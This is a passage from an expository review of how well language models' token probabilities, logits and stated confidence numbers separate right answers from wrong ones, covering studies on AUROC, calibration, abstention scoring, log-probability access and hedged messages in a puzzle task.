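For the ten most accurate models, 99 of the 100 results differed from chance at the 0.0001 significance level. But with thousands of questions, even a tiny advantage over chance is significant. Mixtral's AUROC of 0.537 on WinoGrande met that threshold, though it is too weak to be of much use.

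AUROC rose with accuracy, with a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models. One likely reason is that no score can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of the questions, guesses at random on the rest, and scores everything it knows above everything it guesses. If its overall accuracy is $a$, a fraction $k/a$ of its right answers are ones it knew. Those outrank every wrong answer, while the lucky guesses do no better than a coin flip against them, so

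$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{k}{a}\right)$$

If a model picks at random among four options whenever it can't identify the right answer, 40% accuracy means it can identify 20% of the answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. At 85% accuracy, it can identify 80% of them, and the AUROC is 0.97. Real models score lower because they also give some wrong answers with high confidence.

The same reasoning may explain why WinoGrande had by far the lowest average AUROC, 0.579. WinoGrande offers only two options, so half of all guesses are right. The models were about as accurate on it as on HellaSwag (59.3% and 58.3%), but by the formula, those accuracies correspond to an AUROC of 0.66 on WinoGrande and 0.88 on HellaSwag. The low AUROC puzzled Plaut and colleagues, who suspected that WinoGrande's trick questions were to blame.

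### Calibration and accuracy

Calibration error, however, was not significantly correlated with accuracy (the correlation was −0.21). Plaut and colleagues inferred that better models would rank their answers better without becoming better calibrated. Fourteen models are too few to support the inference about calibration. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong tendency for accurate models to be better calibrated.

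Later results do show such a tendency. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. They computed the token score by averaging the log-probability over the whole reply, including a short explanation, and converting that average back into a probability. The table gives their results for six sizes of Qwen3.

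| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 24.8% | 0.579 | 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 39.9% | 0.539 | 0.616 |
| 4B | 52.9% | 0.418 | 0.654 |
| 8B | 58.7% | 0.363 | 0.572 |
| 14B | 63.2% | 0.292 | 0.700 |
| 32B | 69.7% | 0.149 | 0.688 |

ECE falls with each increase in model size because accuracy rises while confidence stays high. If a model is overconfident throughout, its mean confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, and that sum stays between 83% and 95% here. AUROC improves less regularly, and the 8B model ranks its answers about as badly as the smallest one.

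### A threshold from 20 questions

To show that the ranking was useful, Plaut and colleagues let the models abstain. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned none, and a wrong answer lost one point in one version of the test and two in the other. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50% in the first version, or above 67% in the second. The raw probabilities were too high to compare with those figures, so the researchers used the threshold that scored best on 20 randomly chosen labelled questions. The table shows points per 100 questions for eight of the models.

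| Model | −1 per error, no abstaining | −1 per error, abstaining | −2 per error, no abstaining | −2 per error, abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 | 73.6 | 60.0 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 35.2 | 46.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.0 | 38.4 | 7.1 | 15.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 | 38.8 | 1.7 | 27.0 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 34.4 | 35.0 | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 | 17.0 | −29.4 | −1.5 |
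| Llama 2 7B | −19.0 | −6.4 | −78.5 | −6.6 |
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 | −1.1 | −112.9 | −2.7 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo (AUROC 0.757) and SOLAR (AUROC 0.599) show most clearly that a difference in AUROC can matter a lot in practice. They were equally accurate and started from nearly the same scores, but under the harsher penalty GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 25 points and SOLAR only 8. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 61% of the questions, and its score implies that about 90% of its remaining answers were right. SOLAR abstained on 28%, which raised its accuracy on the rest only from 67% to about 71%.

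The large gains at the bottom of the table mean much less. Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B still scored below zero in both versions, which is worse than a program that never answers. When Plaut and colleagues set the threshold using half of all the questions instead of 20, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and both Falcon models scored exactly zero under the harsher penalty, because the best policy was to answer nothing.

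GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest model, did nearly as well on the harsher score with 20 labels (65.2) as with labels for half the questions (66.0). With ten labels, it gained nothing from abstaining, and Mixtral dropped from 7.1 to 4.9, below its score without abstention. Some losses on individual datasets also don't show up in the five-dataset averages. On ARC-Challenge, for example, abstaining lowered Mistral 7B's milder score from 41.9 to 35.2.

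### Whether post-training only distorts the signal

Plaut and colleagues conclude that post-training distorts the information about uncertainty in a model's probabilities but does not erase it. The probabilities of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B clearly still carry a good deal of this information. The study did not include the pretrained versions of its 14 models, so it does not measure how much information post-training removed.

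Mixtral and SOLAR are about as accurate as GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet their probabilities rank answers hardly better than Falcon 40B's. Post-training may have ruined a good ranking, or the models may never have had one. SOLAR's raw logits did carry some information that its probabilities lacked, with an AUROC of 0.652 against 0.599 for the probabilities. Ties caused by saturation could explain this gap, but the paper does not report how many there were.

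Comparisons of the same model before and after post-training don't settle the question either. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training raised the average Brier score by 0.065, and the chat format by a further 0.015, even though accuracy improved. The Brier score reflects both calibration and refinement, so the increase could come entirely from miscalibration or partly from worse ranking. Tao and colleagues report the opposite trend for Qwen3, with lower ECE and higher AUROC after post-training at every size. But their token score covers the entire reply, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used only the option letters. Tao and colleagues also dropped replies in the wrong format, which made up 17% of all replies on average. Pretrained models are likely to produce more of these, so the two versions of a model may have been scored on different sets of questions.

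The way Plaut and colleagues scored some replies could also have inflated AUROC. When their program found no answer in a reply, it recorded a score of zero and marked the reply wrong, which automatically ranked it below every right answer. Only 1,535 replies, 0.3% of the total, were scored this way, nearly all from eight of the weaker or older models. Spread evenly over those eight, they would add less than 0.005 to AUROC. The problem was greater in an early run of Falcon 7B, which often replied with only a full stop. This made its errors very easy to detect until the researchers removed a line break from the end of its prompt.

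Format failures can make a weak model's confidence seem better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In one of Tao and colleagues' measures, another language model reads each reply and rates its confidence from hedging words such as "probably". Qwen3 0.6B answered only a quarter of the questions correctly, but its AUROC by this measure was 0.763, higher than the 32B model's 0.705. The small model often failed to follow the instructions, and the rating model gave those replies low confidence. Most of them were wrong, which raised the AUROC.

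Plaut and colleagues ran the 12 open models at 4-bit precision, which stores each weight coarsely to save memory. This may account for a little of the GPT models' lead. Tao and colleagues found that compressing Qwen3's weights usually worsened ECE and AUROC, typically by less than 5%, and affected small models more. Plaut and colleagues' prompts also ruled out written reasoning, so their results describe immediate answers and may not carry over to models that reason first.

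### Raw logits and the strength of evidence

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12) as logits of 30 and 28. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that this discards information about the strength of the evidence. A model trained on a question three times, with three different answers, could give the same probabilities as one trained on it 3,000 times with the same three answers. In their view, the second model's greater experience would show up as larger logits.

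Plaut and colleagues' results mostly favor the probability over the raw logit for multiple-choice questions. The probability had the higher AUROC in 10 of the 12 open models, all but Mixtral and SOLAR, and averaged 0.642 compared with 0.620 for the logit. The largest gap was 0.091, in Llama 3 70B.

The raw logit's weakness is that it ignores the other logits. If the top two logits are 20 and 19.5, the model is nearly undecided, and the top answer has a probability of 0.62. If they are 15 and 10, the top answer has a probability of 0.993, yet its raw logit is lower. The log probability, $\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, accounts for the other logits through its second term, which the raw logit omits.

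There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the overall level of the logits carries information. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through softmax, so adding the same amount to all of them leaves it unchanged. Ma and colleagues argue that training restrains the level anyway, and they split the loss into a part that resembles a method for measuring evidence and a part that penalizes large logits. But the split adds and subtracts the same terms, so the total still does not depend on the level. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $j$ is $p_j - y_j$, where $y_j$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 otherwise. These derivatives sum to zero, so the loss never pushes all the logits up or down together. The level could still carry information for other reasons, because the logits all come from the same weights, but experiments would have to show that.

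Ma and colleagues do have experimental support, from questions with free-form answers. They use the largest few logits at each token to measure how evenly the evidence is spread and how much there is in total, then average over the least reliable tokens in the reply. On TruthfulQA, the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.798 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.684 for probability and 0.725 for entropy. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 0.697, 0.612 and 0.640.

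These results are compatible with Plaut and colleagues' because the tasks differ. When Llama 2 is asked to name a president, it gives "Barack" a probability of only 0.377 because many other names would also be correct. A low probability can then mean that the model has learned several correct answers, and the size of the logits may help distinguish this from a lack of knowledge. When only one letter is correct, a high probability on a second letter is a reason to doubt the model's answer. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies Ma and colleagues' argument to models whose logits are unavailable, using the logits of a proxy model trained to imitate them.

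### The margin as a score

The margin is a compromise between the two, since it uses logits but compares the highest with the second highest. Researchers use "margin" for both the gap between the top two logits and the gap between the top two probabilities, which *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) lists separately. With two candidates, both gaps rank questions exactly as the top probability does, but with more candidates the rankings can differ.

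In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) found that the logit margin can still help distinguish an extremely overconfident model's right answers from its wrong ones. Qwen2.5 7B was more than 99% confident in its answers to 69% of 2,816 English medical questions, but only 66% of those answers were right. Its margin still had an AUROC of 0.734, and its error rate was 9.8% on the 20% of questions with the widest margins, compared with 43.9% overall.

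Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, was less overconfident, but its token probabilities were much less useful. On Arabic questions, its mean confidence was 62% and its accuracy was 31%. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.042, but 98% of the rescaled scores were then close to chance level, and the AUROC of its margin was 0.579.

The probability gap can improve calibration without recalibration. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested it on 7,731 facts with a fixed list of possible answers. Their calibration error, a variant of ECE with equal-sized groups, fell from 0.086 to 0.040 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.114 to 0.047 for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It also fell for every other model they tabulated. The Brier score fell for nearly all of the models, though usually by less.

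Much of this improvement arises because subtracting the runner-up's probability always lowers the score, which helps when scores are too high. With two options, the gap equals $2p-1$, so an answer at 0.9 drops to 0.8 and a coin flip at 0.5 drops to zero, even though it is right half the time. Kissling and colleagues did see some underconfidence at the low end. The probability gap is therefore a convenient correction for an overconfident model, but its lower calibration error does not show that it ranks answers better.

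### Token probabilities against stated confidence

The models that Plaut and colleagues tested are several generations old, and later studies agree only in part. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model answered with a letter and then stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The letter's probability had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for the stated confidence. As in the 2024 study, more accurate models ranked their answers better.

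Tao and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Across their 80 models, token scores did worse on average than confidence judged from the model's hedging words. For many models, token scores also did worse than the confidence number the model stated. Several models appear in both studies, though the versions may differ slightly.

| Model | Letter probability, medical | Stated, medical | Whole-reply probability, MMLU-Pro | Stated, MMLU-Pro |
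|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.646 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.565 | 0.638 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.524 | 0.611 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.530 | 0.575 |

Stated confidence has a similar AUROC in both studies, but the token score's AUROC is much lower in the second. The most likely reason is that most tokens in Tao and colleagues' replies belong to the explanation, and their probabilities reflect how predictable the wording is as well as whether the answer is right. Bentegeac and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind. For Llama 3.1 70B, a score based on every token in the reply had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the letter alone. MMLU-Pro is also harder and has more options, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. Tao and colleagues' result is only weak evidence against letter probabilities, because they did not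 test them.

The medical results also show that a heavily saturated score can still be useful. For GPT-4o, the best threshold on the letter's probability rounds to 100%. Answers above it were right 98% of the time and those below it 66%, and the threshold kept 79% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones. These rates are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold using the same questions. The probabilities were of little use as literal estimates of the chance that an answer was right. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.09, only slightly better than the 0.098 it would have scored with a constant forecast equal to its accuracy of 89%. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.35, worse than the 0.25 from a constant forecast of 50%, even though its AUROC was 0.74.

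Token probabilities still work poorly when small models answer hard questions. On exam questions from mainland China, the letter probabilities of Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.1 8B had AUROCs of only 0.56 and 0.59. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used the probability gap to decide which questions a model of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters should pass to a larger one. They tested in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu how well a small gap identified the errors that the larger model would correct. The average AUROC was 0.705 for sorting texts by topic and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but 0.510 on a multilingual version of MMLU-Pro, where the small models answered only 15% to 21% of the questions correctly.

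When half the questions in that last set were passed on to the larger models, choosing them by the gap was no better than choosing at random for two of the three model families, and about one percentage point better for the other. A perfect choice of questions would have brought accuracy to between 33% and 36%, compared with 20% to 25% when choosing by the gap. The small models were often highly confident when they were wrong, so their scores gave little sign of which questions to pass on.

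## GPT-4.1 choosing among 24 puzzle pieces

Temperature scaling can match an overconfident model's average confidence to its accuracy but still leave its probabilities no better than a constant forecast. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, is an example. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied how well it could pick out one of 24 puzzle pieces from a person's description.

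In the puzzle, a person sees a target pattern of four blocks, and the model sees the board and 24 available pieces. The person describes a piece and where it should go, and the model chooses a piece and places it. Descriptions such as "the pink piece" often fit more than one piece. Using recorded games, the researchers marked by hand which piece the person had meant. GPT-4.1 chose the right one in 296 of 554 placements, or 53%.

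The researchers then compared three confidence scores for the piece the model placed. The raw score uses the token probabilities where the model writes the piece's number. The scaled score divides the log-probabilities by a temperature of 16.5, which the researchers fitted on separate data. For the elicited score, a form of stated confidence, they gave the model the same information in a separate request and asked it to write a probability for each of the 24 pieces. The table shows 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

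| Score | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.973 | 0.644 (0.59–0.68) | 0.442 (0.40–0.48) | 0.439 (0.40–0.48) |
| Scaled | 0.531 | 0.623 (0.58–0.67) | 0.157 (0.13–0.21) | 0.271 (0.25–0.30) |
| Elicited | 0.547 | 0.648 (0.61–0.70) | 0.152 (0.13–0.20) | 0.253 (0.23–0.28) |

All three scores ranked right placements above wrong ones more often than chance, but none was significantly better than another. The largest difference in AUROC, 0.025 between the elicited and scaled scores, has a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.08. The paper's abstract describes the elicited score as better than the raw one at separating right from wrong, but their AUROCs differ by only 0.003.

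### Comparison with a constant forecast

The paper's appendix defines the Brier score by whether the placed piece was right or wrong, rather than over all 24 pieces. Always forecasting 53.4%, the model's accuracy, would therefore score 0.534 × 0.466, or 0.249. The scaled score (0.271) and the elicited score (0.253) are both slightly worse than that. They are also worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, which requires no knowledge of the model's accuracy. The elicited score's confidence interval includes 0.249, so its comparison with the 53.4% forecast is best treated as a tie.

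The raw probabilities also score barely better than a constant, with a Brier score of 0.439 compared with 0.441 for always saying 97.3%. The constant's score is (0.973 − 0.534)² + 0.249. Taken literally, the raw probabilities are almost the same as one very overconfident number. Their limited ranking information lies in small differences near 1.

The scaled and elicited scores do worse than the constant because they are still miscalibrated. Their averages are within about a percentage point of the model's accuracy, but their ECE is about 0.15, so they must be too high for some placements and too low for others. The paper describes the elicited score as well calibrated, but an average gap of about 15 percentage points is too large for that description.

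The ECE also indicates roughly how much recalibration could improve the elicited score. The calibration part of the Brier score is an average of squared gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is at least the square of the average gap (the ECE), which is 0.152², or 0.023. Subtracting this from 0.253 leaves a refinement part of at most 0.230. Perfect recalibration on these 554 placements would therefore beat the constant forecast by at least about 0.02, although a recalibration fitted on other data would gain less. By the same calculation, the guaranteed improvement for the scaled score is only about 0.003.

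An AUROC near 0.65 also limits how much abstention can help. If the scores of right and wrong placements followed normal distributions with equal variance, accepting only the half with the highest elicited scores would raise accuracy from 53% to about 64%. That gain might justify asking the person a question before placing a doubtful piece, but more than a third of the accepted placements would still be wrong.

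### Missing candidates

Scaling changed the order of roughly a quarter of all pairs of placements (Kendall's tau between the raw and scaled scores is 0.52). The list of candidates was incomplete here, but temperature scaling can reorder questions even with a complete list.

The researchers could see only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Some of these tokens were not piece numbers, and the pieces listed varied from turn to turn. For the raw score, the researchers divided the placed piece's probability by the total probability of all the pieces on the list. If the placed piece was the only one listed, its raw score was exactly 1, no matter how the model had divided the remaining probability among the other pieces. For the scaled score, the researchers gave every missing piece the same low score and then normalized over all 24 pieces.

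If the placed piece is ahead of another listed piece $j$ by a log-probability gap of $g_j$, and $v$ other pieces are on the list, the scaled score is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{v} e^{-g_j/T} + (23-v)\,e^{-g_0/T}}$$

where $g_0$ is the gap that the researchers' fixed score implies for each missing piece. At a temperature of 1, a piece that trails by 15 hardly matters, because $e^{-15}$ is about 0.0000003. At 16.5 it counts for 0.40, nearly half as much as the placed piece, so it makes a large difference whether that piece is on the list.

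Suppose that on two turns the placed piece leads each of the 23 others by 15, and that pieces missing from the list are given a gap of 60. Nine of the others make the list on the first turn, but only three do on the second, because tokens that are not pieces fill more of the 20 places. The model's probabilities for the pieces are the same on both turns, but the scaled scores are 0.20 and 0.37. Both would be 0.10 if the list included every piece.

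The choice of $g_0$ also affects the fitted temperature. A lower score for missing pieces gives them less weight, so the temperature must be higher to bring average confidence down. The temperature of 16.5 is therefore not directly comparable with the 2.5 that Kadavath and colleagues used, and it doesn't measure how much post-training stretched GPT-4.1's logits.

A user with an incomplete list can still work out how much the missing candidates could change the scaled score, because none of them can be more probable than the last token on the list. In the example with three listed pieces, the scaled score from a complete list could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.45. Fitting an increasing function to the raw score instead would keep its AUROC at 0.644.

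### Access to log-probabilities in late 2026

Even a list of 20 tokens is more than most leading commercial models now provide. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only when the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so requests to those two can't include log-probabilities.

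Developers can call Claude models through OpenAI's software, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field in the reply empty. This fits Hsiao's finding that Claude models have never returned log-probabilities.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Google has since moved in the other direction with its newer models, according to users on its developer forum. One user, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, quotes an error message that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro do not support the feature, which had worked until that day. Another, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, could get log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash but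 not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement. Developers could repeat the comparison of raw and elicited scores on Luna with reasoning off, but not on OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra. Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can read every logit, so no candidates would be missing.

### Pieces that look alike

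GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 returned no log-probabilities, so Poelitz and colleagues used elicited probabilities to compare them with GPT-4.1. They replayed recorded turns to all three models and varied either the instruction or the pieces. The instructions ranged from a full description with the piece's number to "Place the next piece." When they varied the pieces, they kept the instruction fixed and used three sets: one with nothing similar to the target, the original, and one with five added look-alikes.

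They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the elicited distribution,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{24} p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one piece has all the probability and $\ln 24 \approx 3.18$ when all 24 have equal shares. The unit is the nat. The table shows the average change for each step toward a vaguer instruction or a more confusing set of pieces, when the models saw the pieces as images.

| Model | Accuracy, vaguer instruction | Entropy, vaguer instruction | Accuracy, more look-alikes | Entropy, more look-alikes |
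|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −21.2 points | +0.313 | −11.7 points | +0.052 |
| GPT-5 | −20.2 points | +0.510 | −15.9 points | +0.063 |
| GPT-5.5 | −15.5 points | +0.469 | −15.8 points | +0.063 |

For GPT-5.5, one step toward vaguer instructions and one step toward more look-alikes reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, but the vaguer instructions raised entropy about seven times as much. The models also placed fewer pieces as instructions became vaguer, while look-alikes barely changed the number placed. In the paper's headline figures, look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50%.

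A model whose probabilities reflected the ambiguity would have spread them over the similar pieces. Dividing a probability of 0.5 on the target equally among the target and five similar pieces, for example, would have raised entropy by 0.5 × ln 6, or 0.90 nats. GPT-4.1's entropy rose by only about 0.10 nats over the two steps.

The piece with the highest elicited probability changed on 38% of turns between the set without similar pieces and the set with look-alikes of the target. In 79% of those cases, the new top piece was one of the look-alikes, compared with about 15% expected by chance. The highest probability fell by 0.07 when the top piece changed and by 0.06 when it stayed the same, so the distribution was about as concentrated on a wrong look-alike as on the right piece.

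Difficulty in reading the images can explain only part of this. When the researchers replaced the images with written descriptions, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original turns rose from 53% to 66%. But look-alikes still lowered its accuracy by 16 points per step, while entropy rose by just 0.114. The models apparently settled on one piece even when the text described how the pieces differed.

This is grouping loss caused by the other pieces present, and recalibrating the elicited score cannot remove it. A program that also counted how many pieces fitted the description might do better. The test used only elicited scores, so it does not show whether GPT-4.1's token probabilities would have responded any better.

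### Hedges and the people who read them

A weak confidence score can also mislead the person who acts on it. In the recorded games, GPT-4.1 often described its chosen piece vaguely or repeated the person's own words, and it rarely asked for clarification. Poelitz and colleagues asked 210 people in the United Kingdom to read parts of these games and judge the model's placements. They could accept a move, ask the model to change or explain it, or give a more specific instruction, but their choices did not affect the game.

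Each participant saw one of five versions, two of which added hedges (expressions of uncertainty) to the model's messages. In one, the researchers used the right answers to place hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. In the other, they added a hedge whenever the entropy of the model's elicited distribution exceeded 1.34 nats, a rule a real system could use. Both versions also included a precise description of the piece the model had placed.

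| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| Original message and precise description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| Description and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| Description and hedges based on entropy | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |
| Original message and view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 34.8 |

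With the original messages, people accepted right and wrong moves equally often. Accurate hedges and descriptions together cut acceptance of wrong moves from 78% to 36%, which made people about as good at telling right moves from wrong ones as those who could see the board. Half of that improvement came from the description alone, which let people compare the chosen piece with the one they had in mind and required no estimate of uncertainty.

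Hedges based on entropy reduced acceptance of wrong moves only to 50%, and acceptance of right moves fell to 60%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 21.5 points with the description alone to 10.0 with these hedges. That change was not statistically significant, so the paper's warning that such hedges can do more harm than good is plausible but unproven. Accurate hedges did perform statistically significantly better than entropy-based ones.

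The entropy-based hedges were poorly placed. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (69%) were wrong, compared with about 64% of all the moves in the study. People accepted right moves 49% of the time when a hedge appeared, against 87% for the same moves with only a description. They accepted wrong moves that got no hedge slightly more often than with the description alone, 62% against 56%. People may have taken the lack of a hedge as reassurance, but a difference this small could be chance.

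The study was also a particularly hard test of the model's confidence. It used only the first two puzzles from games in which the person could not see the board, and GPT-4.1 was right on just 36% of those placements. The elicited probability of the chosen piece had an AUROC of 0.5 on them, no better than chance, compared with 0.648 in the full set. Hedges based on this score could hardly have helped people find the errors, however they were worded. A better score might produce useful hedges, and the results with accurate hedges suggest how much people could gain.

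Misplaced hedges that make people suspicious of the model's moves in general do little harm when most moves are wrong, but more as the model improves. At the study's accuracy of 36%, the acceptance rates in the table mean that people decided correctly on about 56% of moves with the description alone and 54% with entropy-based hedges. If the model had been right 53% of the time and people had accepted moves at the same rates, the figures would have been 62% and 55%.

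## Models that always write the same confidence number

A model's stated confidence shows only the tokens it wrote, not the probabilities of the others it could have written. A model can therefore write "100" after every answer even though the probability it assigns to "100" changes from one answer to the next.

### What the written number leaves out

At a sampling temperature of zero, a model always writes the most probable token. The table gives an invented example with two questions and a model that assigns probability to only three confidence numbers.

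| | Probability of 80 | Probability of 90 | Probability of 100 | Number written | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Question 2 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 100 | 92.5 |

The model writes 100 both times, but lower numbers are much more probable on question 2. Averaging the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities, preserves that difference. If the model's wrong answers tend to look like question 2, the weighted average will rank them below the right ones, while the written number has an AUROC of 0.5. The weighted average isn't calibrated, since it can't fall below 80 here however often the model is wrong.

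A simpler score is the probability of the top number alone, but it can rank answers differently from the average. An even split between 90 and 100 averages 95, with a top probability of 0.5. A split of 0.4 on 80 and 0.6 on 100 has a higher top probability but averages only 92.

These probabilities are for the tokens in the confidence statement, not those in the answer. They may also vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right, such as the wording of the question, so only experiments can show whether they are useful.

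Recent models often give the same few confidence numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on about 3,100 questions at a temperature of zero, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its confidence scores. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 on 42% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68%.

A handful of distinct confidence scores can still rank answers well, and the reported AUROCs run from 0.74 to 0.88. But Gemini's 0.79 is hard to believe. Gemini was right on 79% of the answers it scored at 100 and on 78% of all its answers, so a score of 100 was almost no evidence that an answer was right. If the three question sets are pooled, those figures limit the AUROC to about 0.57, even if Gemini's lower scores ranked answers perfectly. The reported value is an average over the sets, which could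 exceed that limit only if the sets differed a great deal.

### Five labels scored by log-probability

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the internal numbers that pass between its layers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on a guessing game. Each target model had learned one of 20 secret words, which it would hint at but never write. The oracle received the target's activations and had to name the word. Each oracle made 6,000 attempts, one for each combination of 20 words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle.

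The oracles named the right word in 22% to 43% of attempts. When asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, they nearly always wrote a high number. The oracle built on Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" essentially every time, although it was right only 22% of the time.

The researchers then scored five fixed replies to the same question ("very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high") instead of letting the oracle write its own. They placed each label after the prompt in turn, added up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and used softmax to turn the five sums into probabilities. One score was the probability of "very high". Another was the average of the labels' values, set at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, weighted by their probabilities. The table gives AUROCs, and its last two columns are for scores based on the oracle's guess rather than on a confidence statement.

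| Oracle | Written number | Probability of "very high" | Weighted labels | Answer-token probability | Agreement across 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.516 | 0.812 | 0.819 | 0.840 | 0.829 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.404 | 0.778 | 0.819 | 0.835 | 0.851 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.500 | 0.635 | 0.671 | 0.666 | 0.724 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.531 | 0.813 | 0.821 | 0.905 | 0.887 |

The written confidence number was useless on three oracles and misleading on Qwen3.6-27B, where it was higher on average for wrong guesses than for right ones. The label probabilities were useful for ranking guesses by how likely they were to be right on all four oracles, though only weakly on Gemma-2-9B.

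Switching from numbers to words probably doesn't explain the gain. "Very high" was the most probable label in almost every attempt, so an oracle that wrote its label would have repeated itself just as much. But Torrielli and colleagues did not score the probabilities of the numbers, so the experiment doesn't show how much information those probabilities carried when the oracle wrote "100".

The weighted labels had the higher AUROC on every oracle, but the probability of "very high" was always better calibrated. On the two 27-billion-parameter oracles, its ECE was 0.069 and 0.088, compared with 0.329 and 0.318 for the weighted labels. Part of the reason is that the weighted average can't fall below 0.1 or rise above 0.9.

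The token probability of a single guess did about as well as agreement among 20 sampled guesses. It had a higher AUROC on two oracles and a lower one on the other two, and it needed one generation instead of 20. Agreement was safer for a user who needs accurate probabilities but has no labelled data, because its highest ECE on any oracle was 0.177, compared with 0.255 for the token probability.

The wrong guesses in this game were unusually easy to recognize because at least 98% of them were not among the 20 secret words. The oracle had typically written "secret", "password" or nothing. The AUROCs therefore mostly measure how well a score separates such filler from a real guess, and plausible wrong answers may be harder to detect. If the user has the list of words, they can score all 20 directly and normalize, as with the letters in a multiple-choice question. This raised accuracy to between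 53% and 65%, and AUROC to between 0.92 and 0.96.

### Weighting the digits

In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, a study done at Amazon, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B sort texts from four datasets into categories and write a number for its confidence each time. On SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, the model wrote only eight distinct numbers: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. It wrote 95 for more than half of the sentences.

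The model writes each digit as a separate token, so the researchers weighted the possible digits in each position by their probabilities:

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(\text{tens}=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(\text{units}=d)$$

Suppose the model writes 95. If the first digit was 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, the tens contribute 88. If the second digit was 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3, the units contribute 3.5, and the score is 91.5.

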